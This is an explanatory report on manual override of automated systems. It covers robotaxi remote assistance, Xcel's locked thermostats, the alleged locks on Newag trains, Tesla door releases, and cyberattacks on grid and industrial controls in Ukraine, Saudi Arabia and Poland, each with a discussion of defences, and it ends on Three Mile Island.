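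Tesla lets its staff drive a car remotely as a last resort, starting from a standstill and at no more than 10 mph, so that they can move a badly placed car without sending someone to it. Waymo has a more limited tool, which lets an agent prompt a stopped car to move onto the shoulder of a fast road at 2 mph. As of February 2026, Waymo had used it only in training.

Remote driving would give firefighters more help with a stalled car, if someone answered the call. It also gives an intruder more of the car's functions to take over, and it makes signal delay a safety problem. One study cited by Markey's staff suggests that a delay of 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous. Tesla's speed limit reduces both risks and is still high enough to clear a junction. Remote driving would not solve an overload of calls, though, because moving a car takes an operator longer than answering a question.

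Senator Edward J. Markey's office reported in *Remote Back Seat Operators* that all seven companies refused to say how often their cars need help. Waymo was the only one with agents abroad, and the only one where a substantial share of agents had no US driving licence, because those in the Philippines need only a Philippine one. Waymo says it trains them on local road rules. Average one-way delays ranged from about 100 to at least 300 milliseconds, and no federal standard sets a limit.

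Markey's report also cites evidence against the companies' assurance that their software would ignore dangerous advice. An NTSB investigation found that a Waymo car relied on incorrect information from a remote agent and passed a school bus with its stop sign extended, which is illegal because children may be crossing the road. Markey's report does not establish whether the agent misread the scene, saw an outdated picture or did not know the rule.

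Waymo's description of its agents as advisers is accurate in that the software steers the car, but an agent can still decide whether the car proceeds. When a car waits at a dark junction until an agent confirms that it may cross, the confirmation works as permission. The software can reject an agent's advice, such as a path that would hit a cyclist its sensors detect. This safeguard is weakest when the advice matters most, because the software asks for help when it cannot interpret a scene reliably and is then poorly placed to detect a wrong answer.

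Markey asked the companies for details of any crash or near miss in which remote assistance played a part. Waymo declined, calling such records confidential business information. It instead cited an audit by TÜV SÜD, a certification company, which confirmed that Waymo's programme follows the industry's own guidance on remote assistance. An audit of training and procedures is useful, but the public cannot learn from it how often agents give wrong answers or how often the software catches those errors.

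### Rules on remote staff and emergency access

California's legislature had addressed part of the problem before the blackout. AB 1777, a 2024 state law, requires operators of driverless vehicles to provide a telephone line on which first responders can reach a human within 30 seconds. Operators had until 1 July 2026 to comply, so the requirement was not yet in force in December, when the dispatcher waited 53 minutes.

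The limit covers only answering the call, which is the first step in clearing a road. The employee then has to identify the car, understand what is blocking it, and get it to move or send someone to fetch it. A company could answer every call in 30 seconds and still leave an ambulance stuck behind one of its cars. A limit on the time until the car moves would be closer to what emergency crews need, although no company could always meet it in a city full of stationary traffic.

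AB 1777 also covers emergency geofences, areas marked on a digital map that driverless cars have to avoid. San Francisco's emergency and fire departments want to send their own "avoid the area" notices directly to Waymo's software. This would help crews more than a hotline, since it would keep cars away before anyone has to phone about them. Waymo's representative said at the hearing that he could not commit to allowing this.

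San Francisco cannot impose such a connection itself, because the state holds most of the power to regulate robotaxis. The Public Utilities Commission was already revising its rules when the blackout hit, and it asked the companies what it should change. Waymo replied that the event raised no safety or reliability issue for the new rules to address, since its cars had handled the vast majority of dark signals and it had already made improvements. That reply would be more persuasive if Waymo had disclosed how long its cars blocked the roads and how many agents it would have on duty in the next blackout. Without those figures, the commission cannot check whether the same surge would overwhelm the company again.

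## Thermostats, trains and car doors: when the user has no override

In August 2022, a Colorado electricity company locked about 22,000 customers out of their own thermostats. The company could still release the lock, so it held the override that its customers had lost. In Poland, security researchers reported that a manufacturer had programmed trains to stop working after a rival serviced them. If the researchers are right, the manufacturer had taken the override from the trains' operators. In some Teslas, a crash or a flat battery can disable the electric door latches, and the people inside may not find the emergency release. When a car door has no power and no mechanical release, there is no override, and even the manufacturer cannot open the door remotely.

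### Xcel's locked thermostats

A smart thermostat is connected to the internet, so a company can change its setting remotely. Xcel Energy, which supplies electricity to 1.3 million customers in Colorado, does this through a program called AC Rewards. Members receive a $100 credit for joining and $25 a year, Boston 25 News reports, and in return Xcel may adjust their thermostats on the hottest days of summer to relieve the grid. Members can normally change the setting back, but according to the Washington Examiner's *Power company restricts Denver customers’ thermostats over ‘energy emergency’* (2022), they can't when Xcel declares an "energy emergency".

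Xcel declared an energy emergency on 30 August 2022, when the temperature outside reached 90°F (32°C), and locked thousands of customers out of their thermostats for hours. Denver7's *Thousands of Xcel customers locked out of thermostats during 'energy emergency'* describes how one customer, Talarico, found his thermostat stuck at 78 or 79°F (about 26°C). He had been able to override such adjustments before. Dozens of others complained on social media, and some reported indoor temperatures as high as 88°F (31°C).

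The lock may not have caused the highest temperatures. A thermostat set to 79°F keeps the air conditioner running while the room is warmer than that, so a home at 88°F either had a higher setting or had an air conditioner that could not keep up. In the second case, letting the customer lower the setting would not have made the home any cooler.

Xcel replied that the programme was voluntary, which is fair as far as the terms go, since members had accepted money for giving up some control. But Xcel had never used the lock before in the programme's six years, so members were used to being able to refuse, and many probably did not remember agreeing to anything else.

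The lock gave Xcel a reliable reduction in demand. Suppose the adjustment saves one kilowatt in each home. Across 22,000 homes, demand falls by 22 megawatts, but if four in ten customers override the setting, it falls by only about 13. Customers are most likely to override it on the hottest afternoons, when the grid most needs the reduction. If a shortage gets bad enough, the remaining option is load shedding, which cuts off all of a customer's electricity without their consent. It is reasonable to make members who are paid to take part uncomfortable for a few hours to avoid that.

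Xcel can measure the shortage on the grid, but unlike the household, it cannot tell that someone in the house is ill or that a baby is asleep in the hottest room. Remote staff at robotaxi firms have similar difficulty judging a street they are not on. An intruder in a company's systems could also use the same remote access.

A manual switch that returned control to the household would cost little, but if everyone used it, the scheme would give the grid no relief. Xcel could instead let members override an emergency setting if they give up that year's $25. It could also have the thermostat, which already measures indoor temperature, release the lock automatically above a certain level. Either change would protect the people who most need cooling and keep most of the relief for the grid.

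### The Newag trains

The Polish manufacturer Newag builds the Impuls, an electric passenger train that several regional railways use. In 2022, an independent workshop, Serwis Pojazdów Szynowych (SPS), serviced some of these trains for Lower Silesian Railways, and afterwards the trains would not start. SPS hired members of Dragon Sector, a group of Polish security researchers, who extracted the software from the trains' computers and worked out what it did.

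In a December 2023 presentation, the researchers said that some versions of the software disabled a train after it had stood for days at map coordinates that matched competitors' workshops. Other versions reacted to a replaced component. Railway News' *Hacked Polish Trains* (2025) describes this as alleged "parts-pairing" code, which disables a train if the repair is unauthorised. The researchers also reported that an undocumented sequence of cab controls released the lock. If so, the driver could have overridden the lock but did not know how.

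The coordinates are the strongest part of this evidence, because the locations of rival workshops are unlikely to get into a train's software by accident. But SPS paid for the analysis and competes with Newag for servicing work, so it had an interest in the result.

Newag denies having put such locks in its trains. Krechetov and Savenkova's *Litigation over IT scandal involving Newag trains begins* (2024) reports that the company sued SPS and Dragon Sector in the District Court of Warsaw for defamation and copyright infringement. Newag estimates the damage to its reputation at €1.37 million, according to Railway Supply's *IT Scandal Surrounding Newag Trains* (2024). The copyright case opened on 28 August 2024 with a claim for almost six million złoty, about the same amount.

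Woźniak reports in *Newag admits* that Newag has also admitted that the researchers did not modify the trains' software. This rules out Dragon Sector having planted the locks, but it does not establish who wrote them. The copyright claim may not settle that either, since it concerns what the researchers did with the software. No verdict appears to be public.

The owner of a train normally decides who repairs it. The alleged locks would give that decision to Newag, which could then expect to win more of the servicing work. A manufacturer has a legitimate interest in who repairs a train under warranty, because it may have to pay for a failure caused by someone else's bad repair. But the software could record each replaced part and its date, and Newag could use that record to refuse a claim without stopping the train.

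A mechanical bypass would be a poor remedy for a software lock on a train because it might also bypass passenger safety checks. It costs nothing to leave the lock out, and if a railway wants one, for instance against theft, the manufacturer can give the railway the unlocking procedure in writing. Railways buy trains through large contracts and can insist on these terms before signing, whereas a household can only accept or decline a utility's standard terms.

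### Car doors that need electricity

In an older car, pulling the door handle moves a rod or cable that opens the latch. The handle on a Tesla instead sends an electrical signal to a powered latch, and inside the car a button does the same. If the power fails, someone needs a separate mechanical release. The US road safety regulator, NHTSA, has described the arrangements in two Tesla models, and Michigan Public (2026) mentions a third:

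| Where the person is | How to open the door without power |
|---|---|
| Front seat, 2022 Model 3 | Pull up an unlabelled lever in front of the window switches |
| Back seat, 2022 Model 3 | No mechanical release |
| Back seat, some other Teslas | Remove a speaker cover and pull a cable |
| Outside, 2021 Model Y | No manual way; someone has to connect a 12-volt supply to two points on the car |

People outside the Model Y and in the back of the Model 3 therefore no longer have an override. Those in the front of the Model 3 still have a lever, if they know about it. Tesla's owner's manual describes it, but a passenger on a ten-minute ride will not have read the manual. Tesla also instructs drivers to use the lever only when the car has no power or when otherwise necessary. Most people will therefore never have pulled it before they need it, much like Bainbridge's operators, who get no practice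 because the automation works so well.

Stocktwits' *Tesla Model 3 Faces US Safety Probe Over Emergency Door Release* relays Bloomberg's account that Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, insisted on electric controls for everything, including the doors. Some engineers raised safety concerns. Leaving out traditional handles gave the car a cleaner appearance and reduced the number of parts, and so the cost.

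A mechanical release in every door would probably be cheap in a new design. The 2022 Model 3 already has one in each front door, and far cheaper cars have had one in every door for decades. Adding releases to millions of finished cars would cost much more, because a workshop would have to open up each door and fit new parts.

Bloomberg counted at least 15 deaths in a dozen incidents in which Tesla doors would not open after a crash, according to Fortune (2025). The count does not show how many of those people would have lived if the doors had worked, since some might have died from the crash or fire anyway. There is stronger evidence that the doors mattered in a 2022 crash in Germany that killed two teenagers in the back of a Model S. wallstreet-online's *Teslas Türgriff-Problem* reports that experts from Dekra, a vehicle inspection company, concluded that the teenagers could still have been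 rescued if the rear doors had opened. In a 2024 crash in South Korea, a rescuer could not open the door of a burning Model Y and the driver died, but three official reports did not explain why the door jammed.

### The American investigations

NHTSA opened an investigation into the 2021 Model Y on 15 September 2025. NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2025) covers about 174,290 cars and nine complaints, mostly from parents who had just put a child in the back seat or were about to take one out. The outside handles had stopped working, apparently because the car's 12-volt battery was too weak to power the locks. None of the owners reported a low-battery warning before the handles failed, and four broke a window to get in.

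The releases inside the car do not solve this problem, because a small child may be unable to reach or work them. The parent could work them but is outside the car. In a hot car, finding a second battery and connecting it correctly could easily take too long. The investigation was still under way in October 2026, according to wallstreet-online.

A separate petition concerned the door release lever in the 2022 Model 3. The petitioner's car lost power in a head-on collision and caught fire. He could not find the lever, so he climbed into the back and got out through a rear window. He asked NHTSA to investigate whether the lever was so hard to find that it violated the federal standard for door locks and latches.

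NHTSA refused the petition in July 2026. Its *ODI Resume* (2026) accepts that a hidden release could trap people in an emergency and lead to severe injury or death. But the federal standard does not specify where an emergency release must be or how it must be labeled, so Tesla could not have violated it on those points. The agency also found only one complaint about the hidden release among roughly 179,000 cars, and it concerned the petitioner's own car.

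The lack of a rule is a sound reason to say that Tesla broke none. Having only one complaint is much weaker evidence that the lever is easy enough to find. Few owners lose power in a crash, so few have had to look for the lever, and anyone who died looking for it could not have filed a complaint.

NHTSA did agree to consider a new rule in response to another petition, which asked for a "robust and obvious" way out of every car. Scientific American's *Tesla’s electronic doors are forcing a rethink of car safety rules* notes that this commits the agency only to gathering information and comments. The petitioner wanted the rule to cover cars sold from January 2030. Peter Kurdock, a lawyer for a road safety group, thinks that date is unlikely and says other vehicle safety rules have taken up to 15 years.

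Congress could make the agency act sooner. The *SAFE Exit Act of 2026* (U.S. Congress, 2026) would require every new vehicle to have a manual release that lets people get out when any electrical system fails. A House committee approved it in May as part of a larger bill, but neither chamber has passed it. Scientific American describes the required releases as interior ones, which would have helped the Model 3 driver but not the parents standing outside a Model Y.

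### China's door-release rule

China has gone further than the United States. On 28 January 2026, it approved a mandatory standard for door handles, GB 48001-2026, which takes effect on 1 January 2027 (Monika, 2026, *China issues mandatory safety standard for automotive door handles*). The standard applies to all passenger cars and light commercial vehicles (Günnel, *China's Authorities Issue Standard for Retractable Vehicle Door Handles*).

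The rule requires an outside handle that opens the door mechanically, even after an accident such as a battery fire. The mechanical release inside must be visible and not blocked by any other part of the car. Chinese regulators had seen why the outside handle matters in October 2025, when state media reported that the driver of a Xiaomi SU7 had died in a fire after passers-by failed to open the doors.

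The standard will not change cars already on the road. On 21 August 2026, Tesla and eight other manufacturers announced a recall of about 4.3 million of them, the largest in China's history. The Straits Times' *EV brands including Tesla recall record 4.3 million vehicles in China* (2026) puts Tesla's share at 2.98 million, including the Model 3 and Model Y. Tesla told the Chinese regulator that people might have trouble identifying the mechanical releases after a severe collision and electrical failure. NHTSA had declined to investigate nearly the same problem a month before the recall was announced.

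Tesla's remedy is warning labels and a software update that lowers the windows after a collision. A label should help someone in the front seat find the release faster, but it doesn't help where there is no release. An open window gives people another way out, like the one the American petitioner used, and lets rescuers reach inside. But the window motors also need electricity, so the update works only if the power lasts long enough after the impact to lower the windows.

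The recall is cheap for its size because Tesla can send the software remotely and a label costs very little. Michael Brooks, a safety advocate quoted in Claims Journal's *Tesla Recalls 3 Million EVs in China Over Door Handle Safety* (2026), argues that the recall doesn't fix the main fault, which is that the electronic and mechanical releases are separate. He wants both in the same handle.

Tesla has said that it is working on combining the electric and mechanical door releases. Its design chief, Franz von Holzhausen, said in September 2025 that this would make it quicker to get out in a "panic situation", according to FOX 29's *NHTSA investigating Tesla Model 3 door releases following complaints*. For example, a light pull could work the electric latch and a harder pull the mechanical one. Someone trapped would probably pull harder anyway, so they could get out without knowing about the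 second release.

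## Attacks on control systems in Ukraine, Saudi Arabia and Poland: the value of manual fallback

On 23 December 2015, intruders took over the control screens of three Ukrainian electricity companies and cut off about 225,000 customers. They also wrecked the equipment for restoring power remotely, but crews drove to the substations and switched the power back on by hand within six hours. In 2017, intruders at a Saudi petrochemical plant reached the safety system designed to prevent explosions and toxic leaks, which no crew can undo by hand. In December 2025, an attacker cut off remote control of at least 30 Polish wind and solar farms, but the farms kept generating. Manual fallback is therefore a strong defence against attacks that interrupt service, but a weak one against attacks that could cause explosions or toxic leaks. Companies have to pay for it every year, even if they are not attacked.

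### Ukraine: restoring power by truck

Distribution companies deliver electricity from the high-voltage grid to homes and businesses. Their operators open and close circuit breakers at distant substations from a control room. An open breaker cuts power to everyone downstream until someone closes it.

Sobczak and Behr (2016), in *Inside the Ukrainian hack that put U.S. grid on high alert*, describe operators watching the cursors on their screens move as intruders shut down substations. The intruders had changed the passwords, so the operators could not log back in. The attacks on three companies began within half an hour of each other. At one of them, Kyivoblenergo, the intruders disconnected 30 substations and about 80,000 customers.

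The operators still had the skill and authority to close the breakers, but they could no longer do so remotely. To delay recovery, the intruders erased workstations and permanently disabled the substation devices that relay commands from the control room, so even an operator with a working computer could not close a breaker from there. *Analysis of the Cyber Attack on the Ukrainian Power Grid* (2016), by the cybersecurity training organisation SANS and the North American electricity industry's centre for sharing warnings, E-ISAC, compares this to "blowing the bridges".

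At 6 pm the intruders also cut the backup power to one control centre, which left its operators unable to see their network. Thousands of fake calls swamped a company's customer line. SANS and E-ISAC think the callers wanted to frustrate customers more than to hide the extent of the outage. CyOTE (2025), a case study from Idaho National Laboratory, describes more serious damage to communications, saying that the companies' internal telephone exchange lost its backup power, which made it much harder for responders to talk to each other.

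Crews went to the substations, switched them from automatic to manual, and closed the breakers by hand. Kyivoblenergo had restored power to all its customers by 6.56 pm, less than three and a half hours after the outage began. In an early analysis, SANS put restoration times across all the companies at three to six hours. The substations still had manual controls from Soviet times, as E&E News reported in July 2016, and the crews knew where to go and which breakers to look for.

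Even after power returned, the companies could not trust their networks, and the worst-hit ones spent months in manual mode. *Cyber-Attack Against Ukrainian Critical Infrastructure*, an alert from the US cybersecurity agency CISA, attributes the attack to Russian state hackers. The alert relies on interviews with company staff because the American team could not examine the technical evidence independently. Other investigators saw malware samples and some logs, so there is little doubt about the attack itself, but the restoration times come mainly from the companies.

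The circumstances helped limit the harm from a slow override. The afternoon was unusually mild for December, hospitals had their own generators, and many customers were used to power cuts. SANS and E-ISAC rate the effect on Ukraine's power system as low because the outage was short and affected a small share of customers. Losing control of a chemical reactor for six hours would do far more harm than a power cut of the same length.

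### Why a more automated grid might recover more slowly

SANS praised the Ukrainian crews but warned that utilities more reliant on automation might be unable to restore large parts of their systems manually. A company that can operate every breaker from a control room has little everyday reason to employ people near its substations. To save money, it may cut those jobs and replace old hand controls with digital ones, which can fail at the same time as the remote controls.

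The waiting-time formula for Waymo's remote agents gives a rough idea of how much staffing matters, with substations in place of requests and crews in place of agents. The figures below are invented, apart from the 30 substations:

| Arrangement | Crews | Time per visit, with driving | Last substation back after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compact area, many crews | 10 | 40 min | 2 h |
| Half as many crews | 5 | 40 min | 4 h |
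| Half as many crews, longer drives | 5 | 70 min | 7 h |
| No working controls at the substation | Any number | – | Someone replaces or repairs the equipment |

Marty Edwards, who then ran the US government's emergency team for industrial control systems, likewise told E&E News that a company with its staff in one small region can keep some manual control more easily than one spread across several states.

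Automation may also have made the Ukrainian companies worth attacking. SANS and E-ISAC note that they were interesting targets because intruders could open breakers remotely at a number of their substations. This allowed attackers to black out customers from a distance, but the companies still had the staff and manual controls they needed to restore power.

The warning about more automated grids is a judgement, since nobody has compared two otherwise similar grids under the same attack. Automation also gives operators a better view of the grid, and after an ordinary fault it can restore power to customers before a repair crew sets out. Removing automation to prepare for a rare attack could easily cause more hours of outage than it prevented. The Ukrainian case supports keeping manual controls alongside automation more than it supports returning to a manual grid.

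### Saudi Arabia: intruders in the safety system

A petrochemical plant heats flammable and toxic materials under pressure. Its safety instrumented system has its own sensors and controllers and rarely has to act. If the pressure in a reactor passes a set limit, for example, the system closes the feed valves and turns off the heat, whatever the ordinary controls are doing.

In 2017, intruders put malware that investigators named Triton into the safety controllers of a Saudi plant. The plant shut down in June, but nobody recognised this as an attack. It shut down again in August, and the owner then called in outside investigators.

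FireEye, a security company that worked on the case, published an explanation that December. The safety controllers run their program on several processors at once and check that the copies agree. After the intruders tampered with the controllers, the copies failed this check, so the controllers entered a safe state, which shut the plant down. FireEye thought the intruders had triggered the shutdown by accident while working on a way to cause physical damage. In 2022, the US government published criminal charges against an employee of a Russian state research institute.

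The plant shut down safely because its safety controllers checked themselves and the intruders made a mistake. No operator noticed the tampering and stepped in. Operators had little to notice, since the safety system normally does nothing and looks the same whether it is ready or disabled.

An attack on this system is more dangerous than an attack on the ordinary controls. Suppose an intruder uses the ordinary controls to raise the pressure in a reactor. Alarms sound, and if the operators don't respond in time, the safety system shuts the plant down. The owner loses production, but nobody should get hurt. If the intruder has first disabled the safety system, the same rise in pressure can cause an explosion. Engineers rely on the two systems failing independently, but an intruder with access to both can make them fail together.

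The operators may lose their own override at the same time. In many plants, the emergency shutdown button sends its signal through the safety system, so it depends on the same controllers. Newer products that combine safety and ordinary controls could make an intruder's job even easier, because less separates the two.

The Ukrainian remedy does not work at such a plant. Operators can close some valves by hand, but they cannot replace a safety system that has to act within seconds, and they cannot reverse a burst vessel by switching equipment back on. The closest equivalent to the Soviet-era breaker controls is equipment that works without software, such as a spring-loaded relief valve, which opens when the pressure is high enough and which an intruder cannot reprogram. But a relief valve protects only against excess pressure, and a plant can also release toxic gas if someone opens a valve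 at the wrong time.

### Poland: wind and solar farms that kept running

On 29 December 2025, during cold, snowy weather, an attacker damaged control equipment at wind and solar farms across Poland. CERT Polska's *Energy Sector Incident Report*, which the national cybersecurity team published a month later, counts at least 30 farms.

Each farm feeds the grid through a substation, which the local distribution company monitors and controls remotely. The attacker destroyed the controllers that handle this communication, so the distribution companies could no longer monitor or control the farms, but the farms kept generating. CERT Polska says the attacker also had enough access to disrupt generation. According to the analyses it cites, Poland's grid would have stayed stable that day even if all 30 farms had stopped.

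The attack therefore took away an override without causing the emergency in which someone would need it. SANS had said something similar about Ukraine. Many companies have lost their control-room systems for a time without any customer losing power, because a breaker stays closed until something opens it. The danger grows the longer the outage lasts, because the operator cannot turn farms down if the grid becomes overloaded or its voltage rises as it did in Spain. The substations normally have no staff, so someone has to drive to them, in this case through snow.

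In two cases, the attacker also disabled relays that combine protection with control. A farm can run for a while without its link to the distribution company, but if a relay that should disconnect a damaged line does not work, the fault can do more damage before another device clears it. As in Saudi Arabia, the loss of protection would become apparent only when something else went wrong.

The attacker also tried to erase the computers of a heat and power plant that serves almost half a million customers, but security software detected and blocked the erasing program.

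CERT Polska's *Follow-Up Analysis of the 29 December 2025 Energy Sector Incident*, published in August 2026, describes an attack on a smaller plant that heats the homes of about 50,000 people. At about 7 am, the attacker stopped the controllers of a steam turbine and the water treatment system. A new password on the controllers prevented the staff from restarting them. The staff reset the controllers to their factory settings, which removed the password, and loaded backup copies of the control programs. The plant had a short outage, but no customer lost heat or electricity.

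Unlike the Ukrainian crews, who worked without the automation, the Polish staff got it running again. Their fallback was a set of clean copies and people who knew how to load them. After the Ukrainian attack, SANS and E-ISAC had recommended that companies store such copies securely. Clean copies cost much less than a standing crew, but they help only if the hardware still works. The attacker had also wrecked another controller in the plant, and a factory reset did not restore it.

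Maintenance was under way that morning, so the staff assumed that a contractor had made a mistake. They began the repair at about 7.30 am and were lucky that the attacker, who stayed active in the plant's network until after 10, did not stop the controllers again. If the staff had known about the attack, they could have cut the plant's outside connections before reloading anything.

Resetting the controllers also erased their logs, and the investigation took more than three months. Putting speed first was right because people's heating was at stake in winter. A plant can reset its controllers quickly without losing the logs if it sends them to a separate machine as it runs.

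### Norsk Hydro: weeks of working by hand

The burden of relying on manual fallback for weeks is easier to see in a factory. Norsk Hydro is a Norwegian aluminium producer that had about 35,000 employees in 2019. On 19 March that year, ransomware spread through its computers and locked files, and the attackers demanded money to unlock them. Hydro refused to pay, isolated its plants from the network and switched many of them to manual operation. Staff worked with pen and paper, and in some places retired employees came back to help run the machines.

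Hydro could still phone people with the manual skills that, as Bainbridge warned, later generations may lack.

Manual operation worked much better in some parts of Hydro than in others. Its smelters kept producing metal, but the business that presses aluminium into shapes for customers was still at 70 to 80 per cent of normal output a week after the attack, and one of that business's units had almost stopped. Hydro put the cost of the first full week at 300 to 350 million kroner (roughly $35 million to $40 million), mostly from lost sales in that business.

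A smelter makes much the same metal every day, but workers at a pressing plant need to know the shape, length and due date of each customer's order. That information was on the locked computers. A worker who can run the press by hand still needs the order, so manual fallback has to include paper or offline copies of whatever information the job depends on. A substation crew likewise needs an up-to-date diagram of which breakers should be open.

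Manual fallback helped Hydro despite its losses, since the plants that could run by hand earned money that they would otherwise have lost. But the losses show that a company should not plan to run this way for long.

### Paying for people and practice

Three American specialists, Michael Assante, Tim Roxey and Andy Bochman, argued in 2015 for putting more people and simple, non-programmable controls back into the most important parts of the grid. They recalled a man they called Fred, who used to sleep at his substation and changed settings when told to. They wrote that a utility might need to rehire people like him or build controls that nobody can reach from outside.

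Staffing every substation around the clock would be expensive. Keeping one person on site takes about five employees once shifts, holidays and illness are included, so 30 substations would need 150 people, who would have very little to do on most days. They would also have trouble staying attentive, a problem Bainbridge described in people who monitor automated systems. Crews who cover several substations and do maintenance the rest of the time cost much less and stay in practice. But they take longer to arrive, so a company has to decide which substations cannot wait for a crew.

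In a 2019 war game at the US Naval War College, the players responded to an attack by cutting outside connections for six months of game time. Control Global's *The gap between war games and reality* reports that the utilities were concerned about the financial and personal effects of running manually for so long. Some of them later reconnected their industrial networks to their office networks and the internet as if nothing had happened. Manual fallback could plausibly fail this way even when the equipment works and the staff know what to do, because after months of overtime the managers want the old convenience back.

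Drills can expose some of these problems in advance. SANS and E-ISAC advise companies to rehearse cutting off remote access and separating the control system from other networks. CISA calls for plans to run or shut down a process safely even if its control system is actively working against the operators. This is harder to rehearse than an ordinary power cut because the crew cannot trust the screens. They have to read gauges on the equipment and compare readings by telephone or radio, though the Ukrainian attack damaged the telephones too.

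A written plan is a weak substitute for practice. In January 2016, two American bodies that oversee grid reliability published a review of nine utilities. E&E News reports that all nine had detailed recovery plans, and that the review included 102 pages on ways to improve them. The timed demonstrations that US nuclear regulators use would also suit a grid company. It could disconnect the control room from a few substations on a quiet day, send out the usual night shift, and measure how long they take.

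Some security experts think money spent on manual fallback would do more good elsewhere. Cris Thomas of Tenable, a security company, told E&E News that pursuing manual operation at the expense of cyber defence was "a step backward", and that companies should install better patches and write safer code. He is right that prevention stops many attacks for each one that reaches a circuit breaker, but the choice is less stark than he suggests. Scott Aaronson of the Edison Electric Institute, which represents large US utilities, replied in effect that no protection works every time, so a company that spends everything on protection has no plan for when it fails.

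Gib Sorebo of Leidos, a technology contractor, raised a more practical objection in FCW (2016). Replacing digital equipment with analogue equipment, which works through springs, dials and wiring instead of software, can leave operators unable to see parts of the grid. He suggested replacing only a few critical elements where the loss of efficiency would be small. That seems the best compromise, especially if separate sensors that cannot control anything still show operators what is happening.

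### The American pilot programme

Two US senators, Angus King and Jim Risch, based a bill, the Securing Energy Infrastructure Act, on the Ukrainian recovery. Route Fifty's *Plan to Dumb-Down the Power Grid In Name of Cybersecurity Passes Senate* (2018) reports that they called their approach "retro". An early version would have provided $11.5 million for the national laboratories to test whether analogue and non-digital controls could withstand remote attacks. The Senate passed the bill again in June 2019 as part of the annual defence act, when Utility Dive described it as a study of low-tech replacements for automated systems.

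By the time the act became law that December, its task had broadened, and hand-operated backups were one possible solution among several. The Department of Energy's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2020 (NDAA)* summarises it as a two-year pilot to identify new kinds of weakness in energy equipment and to evaluate technology and standards for isolating and defending the most critical control systems.

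The department set up a task force to do the work. Idaho National Laboratory's *Securing Energy Infrastructure Executive Task Force (SEI-ETF)* lists the members as volunteers from energy companies, manufacturers, standards bodies, universities, laboratories and government. In June 2022, the Department of Energy's *CESER’s Securing Energy Infrastructure Executive Task Force (SEI ETF) Shares Jointly-Developed Work* (2022) announced that two organisations were adopting and extending parts of the results: ISA, which writes standards for industrial automation, and MITRE, which runs a widely used catalogue of security weaknesses.

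A shared catalogue helps engineers recognise a weakness and avoid buying it again. It does not show how much faster a utility recovers if it keeps hand controls and people to work them, or what that costs per year, which are the questions raised by the attack in Ukraine. The programme does not appear to have produced a public trial of this. Utilities deciding whether to keep a crew or an old control panel therefore still have to rely mainly on the example of three Ukrainian companies that were attacked on a mild afternoon.

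### Remote access as an override and a way in

Remote access is often the fastest override a company has. In the invented tank example at the start, being able to close a valve from the control room saved the operator a 25-minute drive. At an unstaffed Polish substation on a snowy day, it might save hours. But anyone who can send a valid command can also operate the equipment. In Ukraine, the intruders caused the blackout by opening the breakers with the operators' own controls.

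The connection can also endanger other sites on the same network. The smaller Polish plant was linked to a private mobile network that the distribution company used for remote control, and the attacker reached the plant through this network from a wind farm. CERT Polska now advises companies to trust such a network no more than the internet if they cannot influence how it is set up.

Cutting the connection stops an intruder who depends on it, but it also prevents operators from using it to override the system. A company with crews near its substations can disconnect at the first serious suspicion, but one without crews may hesitate while the intruder keeps working, because a false alarm would leave its own staff locked out. Manual fallback is therefore valuable even before anyone touches a breaker, since it makes disconnecting less disruptive. The person on duty needs authority to disconnect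 without waiting for a manager.

Several measures make remote access less dangerous without giving it up:

- The company can limit each workstation to part of the network. SANS and E-ISAC give the example of one operator for the eastern breakers and another for the western ones, so an intruder at one desk can black out only half the area.
- It can keep remote access off until an operator on site turns it on, and have it expire after a set time. CISA compares this to the lock that a maintenance worker puts on a machine's power switch.
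- It can separate watching from controlling. A data diode is a device that physically lets data flow in one direction only, so people outside can see the readings but cannot send commands. CISA prefers this to a "read only" setting in software, which an intruder might change.

The controllers in the Saudi plant had a physical key switch for a similar purpose. One position blocks remote changes to the program, but the key was in the other position when the intruders arrived. Engineers need that position to make legitimate changes, and it is easy to leave the key there when the next change is due in a week. An alarm that sounds until someone turns the key back would cost very little.

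Designers could also allow remote commands only in the safe direction. A chemical plant might let a distant operator stop a process but require someone on site to restart it. An intruder could then cause an expensive shutdown, as in Poland, but could not use the link to start a dangerous reaction. This works where stopping is safe, but a breaker on a power grid has no safe direction, because opening it can black out a hospital and closing it can electrocute someone repairing the line. Grid companies that want remote control therefore have to accept that an intruder may gain it too, and keep enough staff within driving distance to take back control on site.

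## Three Mile Island and Überlingen: when people overrode a correct machine

The crews in Ukraine and the staff of the Polish heating plant used their manual controls to repair what intruders had done, but other operators and pilots have used theirs to undo what an automatic system was doing correctly. At the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in 1979, emergency pumps started automatically and would have kept the reactor core under water, but the operators turned them down and the core overheated. Near Überlingen in southern Germany in 2002, an airliner's collision-avoidance system instructed the crew to climb, but they descended because an air traffic controller had told them to, and hit another aircraft. All 71 people aboard the two aircraft died. In both cases trained people did what seemed right to them, and their mistakes are the best argument for giving people fewer chances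 to intervene.

### Three Mile Island: turning down the emergency cooling

The reactor at Three Mile Island used water under high pressure to carry heat away from its core. A tank called the pressuriser, attached to the cooling system, held water with steam above it. A relief valve at the top opened if the pressure rose too high. The operators used the water level in this tank to judge how full the whole cooling system was.

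On 28 March 1979, at 36 seconds past 4 am, the pumps that supplied water to the plant's steam generators stopped:

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 4:00:36 am | The supply pumps stop, and the relief valve opens as the pressure rises |
| 8 seconds later | The reactor shuts down automatically |
| 13 seconds | The relief valve should close but sticks open |
| 2 minutes | Emergency pumps start automatically and inject about 1,000 gallons (3,800 litres) a minute |
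| About 4½ minutes | An operator stops one pump and cuts the flow to less than 100 gallons a minute |
| 5½ minutes | Water in the cooling system starts to boil |
| 4:11 am | An alarm signals high water in the sump of the reactor building |
| 5:14 to 5:41 am | Operators turn off the four pumps that circulate water through the core |
| 6:15 am | The water is below the top of the core |
| 6:22 am | Operators close a backup valve, which stops the leak |
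| About 7:20 am | Operators restore the full injection, but only for 18 minutes |

The operators cut the flow because the water level in the pressuriser was rising. They had learned in training never to let the system fill completely, because the pressure is hard to control without a cushion of steam. But the system was losing water through the stuck valve. As the pressure fell, water in the reactor boiled, and the steam pushed the remaining water up into the pressuriser, so the level there rose while the reactor emptied.

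A light on the control panel also misled the operators. It showed only that the control system had sent the signal to close the relief valve, but they took it to mean that the valve had closed. One emergency procedure listed a temperature of 200°F (93°C) in the drain pipe below the valve as a sign that the valve was open. The shift supervisor remembered readings of about 230°F, but he dismissed them because the pipe usually ran hot from a small leak. More than 100 alarms went off in the early stages, and the printer that logged them fell over an hour behind.

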